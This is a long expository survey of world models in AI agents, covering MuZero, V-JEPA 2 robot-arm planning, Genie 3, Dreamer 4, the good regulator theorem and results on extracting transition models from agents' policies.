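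MuZero normally uses its predicted policy to guide the search. When He and colleagues restored that policy, planning modestly improved on the policy's own choices in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy keeps the search on moves that the agent often makes, where the model is most accurate. In the scoring example, the search ignored the move that had a probability of 0.001. Ignoring such moves saves time, but it also seems to protect the agent from the model's errors, much as the TCV team's penalties kept its policy away from plasmas that the simulator modeled inaccurately.

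These results seem to conflict with the Go experiment, in which MuZero's model still worked in searches 100 times longer than those in training, but the two tests measured different things. The Go program's predicted policy and value network guided its search, so it rarely explored unfamiliar lines of play. He and colleagues also worked on a much smaller scale than DeepMind and used different games, so it isn't clear how badly the Go model would have done in a free search.

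Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to compute values and policies, and that planning adds relatively little. They cite Hamrick and colleagues, who found that searching during training helps MuZero mainly by producing better data and targets. In most of the tasks, searching after training was not significantly better than following the predicted policy.

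Researchers can also look for the board in the hidden state. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games along with a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state. In 9×9 Go, the decoder reproduced the stones accurately, and the picture stayed clear for a few imagined moves. In the Atari games, small moving objects were often blurred or missing. The pictures became much worse beyond five imagined steps, the number used in training.

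Training with the decoder pushed the hidden states to keep information about the board, so this result doesn't show that ordinary MuZero stores it. The extra information made little difference to how well the program played. The version with the decoder did slightly better in Go than the version without it, and in Breakout it scored 359 while the other scored 383.

In Breakout, the decoded picture often lacked the ball, the one object the player has to follow. The program could hardly have scored 359 without some record of where the ball was. The decoder probably left it out because the ball covers so few pixels that omitting it barely affects the decoder's error. If so, a model trained to predict pixels could make the same omission, which is one reason some robot designers prefer to predict learned features.

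### Usefulness before accuracy

Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Should Models Be Accurate?* that the purpose of a model should be to help the agent learn. They accept that a perfectly accurate model is out of reach and, because of value equivalence, unnecessary. They add that an accurate model may not even be the most useful one. For example, suppose the robot stores a separate value for each of ten rooms that have the same exits and the same value. With an accurate model, it has to practise in all ten to learn their values. A model that generates an imaginary experience of being in all ten rooms at once lets it correct all ten values in one step.

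Saleh and colleagues trained a model to invent experiences, which they judged only by whether practising on them improved the agent's predictions of real events. They tested this in a simulated hallway of 18 squares, where the wind carries the agent along and the agent only has to predict its future reward. The reward changed without warning every 300 runs. In one phase the agent earned 1 for finishing in the top row, and in the other it lost 1 for finishing in the bottom row.

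The agent with this model predicted its reward more accurately than one that learned only from real events. It also did better than an agent that replayed only the real experiences that stayed true in both phases. An agent that replayed all its past experiences did worst, because they included rewards that no longer applied. The test was very small, however, and the agent had no decisions to make, so a model that speeds up prediction in a hallway might not help an agent choose between actions.

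Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, apply a similar argument to language-model agents that write machine-learning programs. These agents write many versions of a program and run each one to score it, which can take hours. Some save time by asking a language model to reason about how two programs would run and then name the better one. Lee and colleagues instead train a model to estimate directly which program would score higher.

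They prove that predicting the run can't improve on the best direct choice, because the prediction uses only the task and the code, which the direct chooser also has. Prediction can also make the choice worse. In one of their examples, each program's log has one 0-or-1 entry for success and ten for irrelevant details. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%, but on average 10% of A's irrelevant entries are 1s, compared with 90% of B's. A simple model that fits a single rate to each program's whole log estimates 16% for A and 85% for B, so it always picks the worse program, even though it is the most accurate model of its kind. Lambert and colleagues' cart-pole model showed the same conflict between fitting the data and choosing well.

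The proof compares the best possible choosers, not real networks of limited size, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning about a run can help a real network. Their model, ForeCritic, was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known real scores. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53 to 62% for general-purpose language models. Three existing agents finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, with similar or better scores, when ForeCritic replaced most of their test runs or the language model's judgement.

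Part of ForeCritic's advantage must come from training on this kind of comparison, since it was right only 54.5% of the time before that training. The general-purpose models had no such training, so the test doesn't show how much skipping the prediction helps. ForeCritic's accuracy also fell to 71.5% when both programs in a pair were new to it, and all 26 tasks in the test had appeared in training. It might do worse on a new task, where an agent could still get a reliable answer by running the programs.

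## A robot arm that predicts features instead of pixels

MuZero learned what to keep in its hidden state from rewards and final results, which games always supply. A robot arm that has to pick up whatever cup is on an unfamiliar table has no score to learn from. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for such an arm that Meta trained on video without rewards. The model predicts a latent representation of the next camera image rather than the image itself. This representation is a learned summary of the image, made up of a grid of numbers, or features. The team then used the model to control real arms in two laboratories.

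### What pixel prediction costs

Suppose that in the images from the arm's camera, the cup covers 400 pixels and a houseplant in a draught covers 10,000. If a model is equally wrong about every pixel, the plant adds 25 times as much to its total error as the cup does. In practice the plant will add even more, because nobody can predict how each leaf will flutter. A model trained to reduce this error will use much of its capacity to predict the leaves, although nothing the arm does depends on them. Assran and colleagues want a model to represent what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field.

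V-JEPA 2 turns each image into a 16 × 16 grid of features with 1,408 numbers in every cell. That makes 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 colour values in the image itself. The advantage of predicting features is that they can leave out details that a pixel model would be penalised for getting wrong, such as the exact position of every leaf. The model is penalised only for errors in what the features record.

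### Two stages of training

The first stage trained the encoder, the network that turns images into features, on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The training program hides blocks of each clip, and a second network, the predictor, has to work out the features of the hidden blocks from the rest. Both networks learn by reducing

‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, Δ marks the positions of the missing blocks, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, which the program counts only for the hidden blocks. Ē is a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly.

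Internet video doesn't include the commands a robot would need to produce the movements on screen. For the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a Franka Panda arm by remote control. They used about 23,000 recordings, less than 62 hours in total, including failed attempts, and gave the model no information about the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

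Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. The predictor takes the current features, the arm's position and an action, and computes the features of the image a quarter of a second later. The team also trained it to predict a second step from its first prediction, because errors grow when a model builds on its own output. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

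### Choosing an action

The researchers tell the arm what to do by giving it a picture of the result, such as the gripper holding the cup. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal image.
2. It draws 800 random actions, predicts the features that each would lead to, and measures how far these are from the goal's features.
3. It keeps the ten best actions and draws the next 800 from a distribution fitted to them. After ten rounds, it takes the average of the final distribution.
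4. The arm carries out that action, and the camera takes a new image.

The distance in step 2 is ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁, where a is the action, s the arm's position, z the current features and z_g the goal's features. The method is model predictive control with a planning horizon of only one action. The team limited each action to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the training data.

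In one test, Assran and colleagues computed this distance for a range of possible movements. The correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the distance was smallest for a movement of about 5 cm in the same direction. Since the program plans again after every action, such an error mostly leads to extra moves. In all three reaching tests, the gripper got to within 4 cm of its goal.

Looking one action ahead works only if each good move makes the scene look more like the goal. That isn't true of moving a cup across a table, because the gripper may first have to move away from the cup's destination to fetch the cup. For these tasks, the researchers did part of the planning themselves by supplying three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program worked toward the first picture for four actions, the second for ten, and the third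 for four.

### Results in two laboratories

Neither laboratory appears in Droid, and the team collected no training data in either. Each had a Franka arm and a single low-resolution camera. The team compared its system with Octo, a policy that copies human operators and has no separate model of its environment. Octo had already been trained on over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on all of Droid. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

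| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it alone, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp. Starting positions varied between trials, and 20 trials give only a rough estimate. Still, V-JEPA 2-AC did much better than Octo on most tasks that involved an object.

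The team also compared it with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia with 7 billion parameters. They trained Cosmos further on Droid and ran it in the same planning loop in the second laboratory.

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Candidate actions per round | 80 | 800 |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
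| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds to evaluate each candidate action. V-JEPA 2-AC, the feature model, took about 0.002 seconds, making it 150 times faster per candidate. Planning an 18-action pick-and-place takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and just under 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC, or about 16 seconds per action. That would be far too slow for controlling a drone or a plasma, but the arm can wait that long because a cup on a table stays where it is.

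The comparison was uneven because Cosmos could try only a tenth as many candidates and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. Cosmos also makes its predictions in a compressed latent space rather than in pixels, and the team measured the distance to the goal in that space too. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that many video generators work this way, so the two approaches don't simply divide into latent and pixel prediction. A more accurate distinction is that Cosmos's representation has to contain enough information to redraw the picture, while V-JEPA 2's doesn't.

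The arm's success also depended on the camera's position. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one for all the experiments. When they later moved the camera around the table, the directions the model inferred rotated almost in proportion to the camera's angle. Its inferred movements were off by about 1.6 cm on average, for real movements of about 5 cm.

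Because most of this error is a rotation, a robot could correct it by making random movements, comparing them with the ones the model infers, and rotating all later actions to match. Assran and colleagues suggest this method but didn't use it in their experiments. The Delft drone corrected its camera angle in a somewhat similar way.

### Collapse and missing features

If an encoder turned every image into the same list of numbers, the prediction error would be zero, but the features would be useless. Zhu uses this example to show that accurate prediction in a latent space isn't enough. With this encoder, every action by the robot arm would seem to reach the goal equally well. Researchers call this failure representation collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't fail this way, because its target is the image itself, which training can't change.

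V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse with a second encoder, Ē, which supplies the targets and whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's. At each training step, Ē's weights keep 99.925% of their old value and take 0.075% from the main encoder, so an old difference between the two encoders takes about 920 steps to halve. The program adjusts only E and P to reduce the error. A change to the main encoder therefore can't immediately reduce the error by making the targets simpler, because the targets come from an older version of it that still gives different images different features.

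An encoder that outputs a constant would still have zero error, so this method makes collapse less likely but not impossible. The encoder can't collapse in the second stage because it is frozen. Zhu describes another method, used in LeWorldModel, that pushes the features towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Constant features have no spread, so this method would penalize collapse heavily.

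An encoder can also lose one important feature and keep the rest, which is harder to notice. Zhu calls a representation control sufficient if an agent that uses it can do as well as one with the full history of observations and actions. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes V-JEPA's kind of training as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". But the training error measures only whether features are predictable. Suppose a small lamp on the table turns red at unpredictable moments to signal that the arm should stop. Nothing else in the video indicates when this will happen, so training does little to make the encoder record the lamp, although the arm needs the signal. Training on rewards, as in MuZero, could make the encoder record it.

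To see what the features had kept, Assran and colleagues trained a decoder to turn them back into images. The encoder was frozen, so training the decoder couldn't add detail to the features, whereas it could when Guei and colleagues trained a decoder with MuZero. The decoded images showed the arm, the cup and a shelf against a blurred background. The predicted cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed where it was when the gripper was open. By the end of the sequence, the predicted cup was slightly lower than the real one. The features clearly kept what these tasks needed, but they could have lost a detail such as a chip in the cup's rim without affecting any of the results.

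### Generated worlds that keep the detail

Keeping visual detail is most justified when nobody knows what the agent will have to do. Grimm and colleagues' proofs about value equivalence support this, since a model that has to serve many different goals must be close to exact. If someone later asks the arm to set aside all the chipped cups, a model that reproduces the whole image might still be useful.

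Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a text description and lets a user move through it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that the model produces 24 images a second and that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. If the user turns back to a place seen a minute earlier, it usually looks the same. The user can also change the weather or add objects by typing. Google's *Project Genie*, which announced a public prototype for subscribers in the United States, argues that general AI will have to cope with the diversity of the real world, not just a single environment such as chess.

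DeepMind tested whether such worlds could help train agents by placing its game-playing agent SIMA in several of them. SIMA received a goal and sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated what came next without any information about the goal. Unlike MuZero's model, Genie 3 therefore couldn't leave out details irrelevant to the goal. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that agents can take only a limited range of actions in these worlds, that interactions between several agents are hard to model, and that Genie 3 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. The delivery robot therefore couldn't rely on Genie 3 to practice in its own building.

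Dreamer 4, also from DeepMind, trains an agent entirely inside a learned simulator. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of recorded play from Minecraft, a video game where players dig for materials and build tools. They trained a network to compress each image and rebuild it, often with much of the image hidden. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict the compressed images that follow from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. So Dreamer 4 also predicts features, but its features must hold enough information to rebuild the image.

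The team next trained the model to predict rewards and copy the players' actions. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on sequences that the model generated, with no access to the game. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. The team's agent found diamonds in only 0.7% of games, but no earlier agent had found any without practising in the game.

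Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the learned simulators. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's version of Minecraft, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator, which tended to add large structures the player hadn't built. But Dreamer 4 bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Like V-JEPA 2, Dreamer 4 needed few recordings with actions. Training with actions for only 100 hours of the recordings gave the model 85% of the benefit of having them all, as judged by one measure of image accuracy. Another measure showed the full benefit. The team also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. The arm moved only in generated video, so this doesn't show that a policy trained in the model would work on a real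 arm.

An experiment with the previous version, DreamerV3, also supports keeping detail. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the researchers stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the features, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Rewards may be too rare for a network to learn from them everything it should keep, even when the task is known.

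### Comparisons from 2026

By 2026, researchers were comparing the two approaches under more equal conditions. In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a feature model that takes its actions as text, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". This let them combine data from different robots, even though the same numbers can mean a distance for one robot and a force for another. They compared it with a diffusion model, which makes predictions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Both models had the same training data, text commands and image encoder. The feature model took a sixth as much computing to train and planned 13.9 times faster. The researchers call the models' planning performance comparable in the abstract but claim in the introduction that the feature model did better, so speed is the clearer advantage.

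The same work suggests that pretraining may matter more than whether a model predicts features or pixels. Across five simulated tasks, LeWorldModel, which predicts features, had an average success rate of 28.1%, and DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, had one of 30.2%. Both learned only from recordings of those tasks, without rewards. Two feature-predicting models with encoders pretrained on large image collections averaged 62.3% and 64.6%, and LaLa-World averaged 72.1%. If V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos had started from equally useful pretraining, the gap between them might have been smaller.

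Both approaches also become unreliable when the goal is far away. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how far away a goal image can be before a model is no longer useful for planning. They had models predict five steps ahead and checked whether the predicted result of an expert's actions was closer to the goal than that of random actions. It reliably was only for goals five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't help.

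Even a perfect model had trouble with distant goals. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, success fell from 92% with goals five steps away to 41% with goals twenty steps away, about the same as the learned model's 40% at that distance. Planning failed because it judged actions by how close they brought the scene to the goal, which doesn't work for tasks that need a detour, such as fetching the cup. Predicting all the way to a distant goal raised success from 30% to 47%, and supplying expert pictures of nearby intermediate goals raised it to 76%. Assran and colleagues' three pictures probably helped their arm for the same reason.

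The study also compared encoders. V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's encoder, ranked first or second in all three tests. With V-JEPA 2.1, training to predict several steps ahead doubled the useful range from five steps to ten. The same training didn't extend the range with VideoMAEv2, an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels. But the encoders also differed in their training data and feature format, so Alrasheed and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the type of prediction alone.

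Neither of these 2026 studies used a model to control a physical robot. Their only evidence from real robots comes from scoring models on recordings. LaLa-World scored 40.2 on Droid recordings, slightly below V-JEPA 2-AC's 42.9 but within the margin of error. On recordings of a different type of arm, V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions when the goal was one step away but did little better than chance when it was ten steps away. *DUET-DINO* (2026) adds that feature models still struggle with fine control of the gripper and mostly depend on one external camera, while video generators are slow and can produce physically impossible scenes.

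A model that predicts only a short way ahead can still help a policy that already produces roughly the right actions. Alrasheed and colleagues took a policy that turns images and written instructions into actions, had it generate eight options at a time, and used the feature model to choose among them. On 16 simulated tasks, this raised the policy's success rate from 65% to 77%.

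## Whether agents without an explicit model still contain one

The plasma controller, the racing drone, MuZero and the robot arm each relied on a model that engineers deliberately built or trained. Purely reactive robots and networks trained only to copy people have no such component. Researchers have argued for more than fifty years about whether these agents can do without a model or whether any agent that acts well enough must contain one implicitly.

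### Robots that react

In 1991, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots don't need an explicit model of their environment. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), he claimed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that sense and act in a loop, without learning explicit representations. For example, if someone moves a chair, a robot's stored map becomes out of date, but the robot can look again to see where the chair is.

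Brooks built robots on this principle. One of them, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control. The lowest layer steered it away from nearby objects, the next made it wander in random directions, and the third sent it towards distant places it could detect. A later robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from desks in the laboratory's offices. Its parts coordinated by sensing physical changes instead of sending each other messages. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped in front of a can, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers.

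Herbert didn't need to predict where the can would be, because the beam detected the can when it got there. But Herbert did only one task. Without a map, it probably couldn't have fetched a can from a particular office on request, or found another way there if someone had locked a door.

### The good regulator theorem

Two decades earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had claimed to prove the opposite. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. In their setup, an event S happens in the system, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

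H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

It is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and a room is comfortable if the regulator cools it on hot days and heats it on cold ones. One regulator always cools on hot days, but on cold days it either heats or does nothing, with equal probability. The room is comfortable 75% of the time and chilly 25% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero.

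The proof generalises this example. If a regulator's responses to the same event sometimes lead to different outcomes, it can always reduce the entropy by favouring the more common outcome. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event therefore all lead to the same outcome. It may still choose among those responses at random, but the randomness is unnecessary. Without it, each event in the system leads to exactly one response.

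That is all the theorem proves. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They infer that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators, which they describe as unnecessarily complex, are not models, so the paper's title overstates the theorem.

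A more serious problem is that the mapping can give the same response to every event. Richens and colleagues make this objection and cite a 2021 discussion by the researcher John Wentworth. For example, a heater that runs all day might take a room to 40°C whatever the weather. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is minimal and the heater is an optimal regulator, however uncomfortable the room is. Its constant response therefore counts as a "model" of weather it can't detect. Even the regulator that responds correctly to hot and cold days has only a rule for what to do and doesn't predict anything.

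### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the theorem's slogan but changes what "model" means. It treats the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in steps. An observer chooses which states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined states that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

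A thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19 and 21°C. The room warms by 1°C a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1°C a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21°C, turns it on at 19°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the heater starts on at 19°C, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C, and off at 20°C. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and "off" as a belief that it is at 20 or 21°C.

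These ascribed beliefs also have to change in a reasonable way. Suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 21°C. A person who believed the temperature was "19 or 20" and knew how the heater works would conclude that the room is now at exactly 21°C. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for "20 or 21". This is vaguer than the person's conclusion but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information in this way, as long as they never rule out anything the person would still consider possible.

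Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can ascribe beliefs to it that update like this and always place the environment in a good state. The theorem covers agents that can't observe everything around them, and it needs no extra assumption about simplicity. But it also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the observer can ascribe only a single, unchanging belief to it. They call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with every clue.

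Every successful regulator passes this test, so it can't settle the argument with Brooks. It would be more informative to ask how much the ascribed beliefs depend on the agent's internal state. The beliefs ascribed to Herbert would change a little as its wheels stopped and its hand closed.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, repairs the theorem without an observer. Like Lewandowski and colleagues, he measures a description by the length of the shortest program. He defines a regulator as containing a model if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. Suppose the regulator makes the world's output Δ bits shorter to describe than it would be with the regulator off. Assuming that simpler worlds and regulators are more probable to begin with, Ruffini proves an upper limit on the probability of any pair of world and regulator. The limit halves for every bit by which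 their shared information falls short of Δ. A regulator is therefore unlikely to have a large effect without containing a model, but it can. For example, a regulator that presses a mute button can silence a very complicated noise, although its program is too short to share much information with anything.

### Reading probabilities off a policy

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher standard, counting something as a model only if it approximates the environment's transition function and so can predict what each action will do. They prove that anyone can extract such a model from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent, without looking inside the agent.

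The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the full state. It must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out accidents the agent can't recover from, such as the delivery robot falling down the stairs and staying broken.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the lift, press the button, and be on floor 3 at the next moment", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate relative to the best possible policy can be at most δ. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, although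 the proof uses only a few of them.

Suppose the delivery robot gets through a heavy swing door on 30% of its attempts, and an engineer wants to find this number from the robot's policy alone. The engineer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left now and then get through the door on at most k of its next ten attempts, or turn right now and then get through on more than k. The first turn shows which option the robot is pursuing and has no effect on the door.

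| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

As the engineer raises k, a perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives 0.3, the correct probability. An agent with δ = 0.1 also has to switch at 3, because turning the wrong way at 2 or 3 would lower its chance of success too much. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the engineer's estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

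### How accurate the extracted model is

More attempts give a more precise estimate, for the same reason that more coin tosses give a better idea of whether a coin is fair. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The opening turn adds one step to the goal, and each attempt adds two, one to reach the door and one for the outcome. The ten attempts above therefore make a goal of depth 21.

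For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the denominator is 99 × 0.9, or 89.1. If P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5 / 89.1), or about 0.075. If P = 0.01, it is at most √(0.0198 / 89.1), or about 0.015.

The second error is smaller but more harmful because it exceeds the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard without learning whether an event happens once in a hundred attempts or never. Under the bound, guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of P requires a depth of about 220 when P = 0.5 and about 22,000 when P = 0.01. Under the theorem, capable agents can therefore be ignorant of rare events, including dangerous ones.

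Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs to succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. If it does so for goals of depth 10,000, the error for P = 0.5 is still at most 0.022. Small differences in probability have large effects over long sequences. A robot that succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps 37% of the time, compared with only 13% if the probability is 0.98. An agent that chooses well between such sequences has to reflect this difference somehow.

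The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan or that the model exists as a separate part of the agent. Other researchers look for models inside a network by training a probe, a small program that predicts something, such as the position of game pieces, from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that a successful probe may have learned some of this information itself. Their method avoids that problem and works without access to the network's internals, but it can miss knowledge that an agent has and doesn't act on, such as an accurate map in an agent that plans its routes badly.

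### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at n = 1 because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so no other method could guarantee recovering them from such an agent.

Suppose "forward" takes the robot through a door with probability 0.6 and "left" does so with probability 0.2. The best choice is "forward" if the goal is to be through the door at the next moment, and "left" if the goal is not to be through it. The choices would be the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8. For immediate goals, the agent only has to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely either is to work.

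The theorem doesn't rule out robots that work without a world model, like the ones Brooks built, whose reflexes each respond to the present situation. The robot Herbert completed a task that took many steps, but the theorem doesn't apply to it either, because it had only one fixed goal.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then used a simpler version of their procedure to extract a model from each agent's policy. The table shows the error in the extracted probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of experience.

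| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's standard. The procedure still worked when the agents did well on average, which matters because a real agent is unlikely to be competent at everything. As the agents became able to handle deeper goals, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as the theorem's bound.

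Deeper goals eventually stopped helping, probably because the remaining error came from the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps, an agent tried each combination of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the last row.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about agents without an explicit model, because the agents it tested had one. Each learned a transition function from its experience and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the resulting policy, so the test shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist. Running it on an agent that had learned purely by trial and error would be more informative.

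### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and always observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent can partly hide its ignorance by choosing at random. If it tosses a fair coin between the two halves of every either-or goal, it always does at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half. It also gives a weaker guarantee. With a failure rate of 0.1, 50 attempts and P = 0.5, the error could be as large as 0.12, compared with about 0.075 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

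Cifuentes proves that the result extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the required state. The only decision that matters is the first one, where the agent has to pick the more likely half of the goal.

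This makes the theorem look less surprising. An agent that reliably picks the more likely of two outcomes must reflect their probabilities in some way, and the either-or goals require little more than such choices. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, an agent can achieve any goal about its observations without knowing anything about the underlying states. He also suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Real robots usually face both limitations, since they can check their success only through their sensors and must finish before their batteries run out.

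Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, a goal such as "at most three successes in ten" combines every possible order of successes and failures. His version compares only a run of successes with a run of failures. With the swing door, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.343, and four failures in a row 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. Those two choices alone place P between about 0.28 and 0.32.

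Neither version guarantees that an agent could cope with a change in the environment itself. Suppose a fire alarm and the office doors are linked, so the alarm always starts ringing at the same moment the doors close. The transition function gives the same probability of both happening together whether the alarm closes the doors or the closing doors set off the alarm. An agent can plan with that function for any goal in the building as it is. If an electrician disconnects the two, the agent also needs to know which one caused the other. Richens and colleagues infer from this that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

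### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined what a neural network learns about a city's streets without being given a map. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on taxi trips in Manhattan, each described by a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The trained networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time and nearly always produced a valid route to the destination.

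Although this seems to suggest that the networks had learned the street map, they often treated routes ending at the same junction differently. A network with a correct map would treat such routes alike, because they allow exactly the same next turns. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that best fitted the routes a network generated. It included streets that don't exist, some running in physically impossible directions or passing over other streets.

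The researchers then forced detours by occasionally replacing the network's chosen turn with a different legal one. With 1% of turns replaced, a network trained on shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its trips. A 40-turn trip has about a one-in-three chance of at least one detour, so a drop of this size on trips of that length would mean that a single detour usually made the network fail. Networks trained on random wandering handled detours much better and had more accurate maps, presumably because their training included reaching places from unusual positions.

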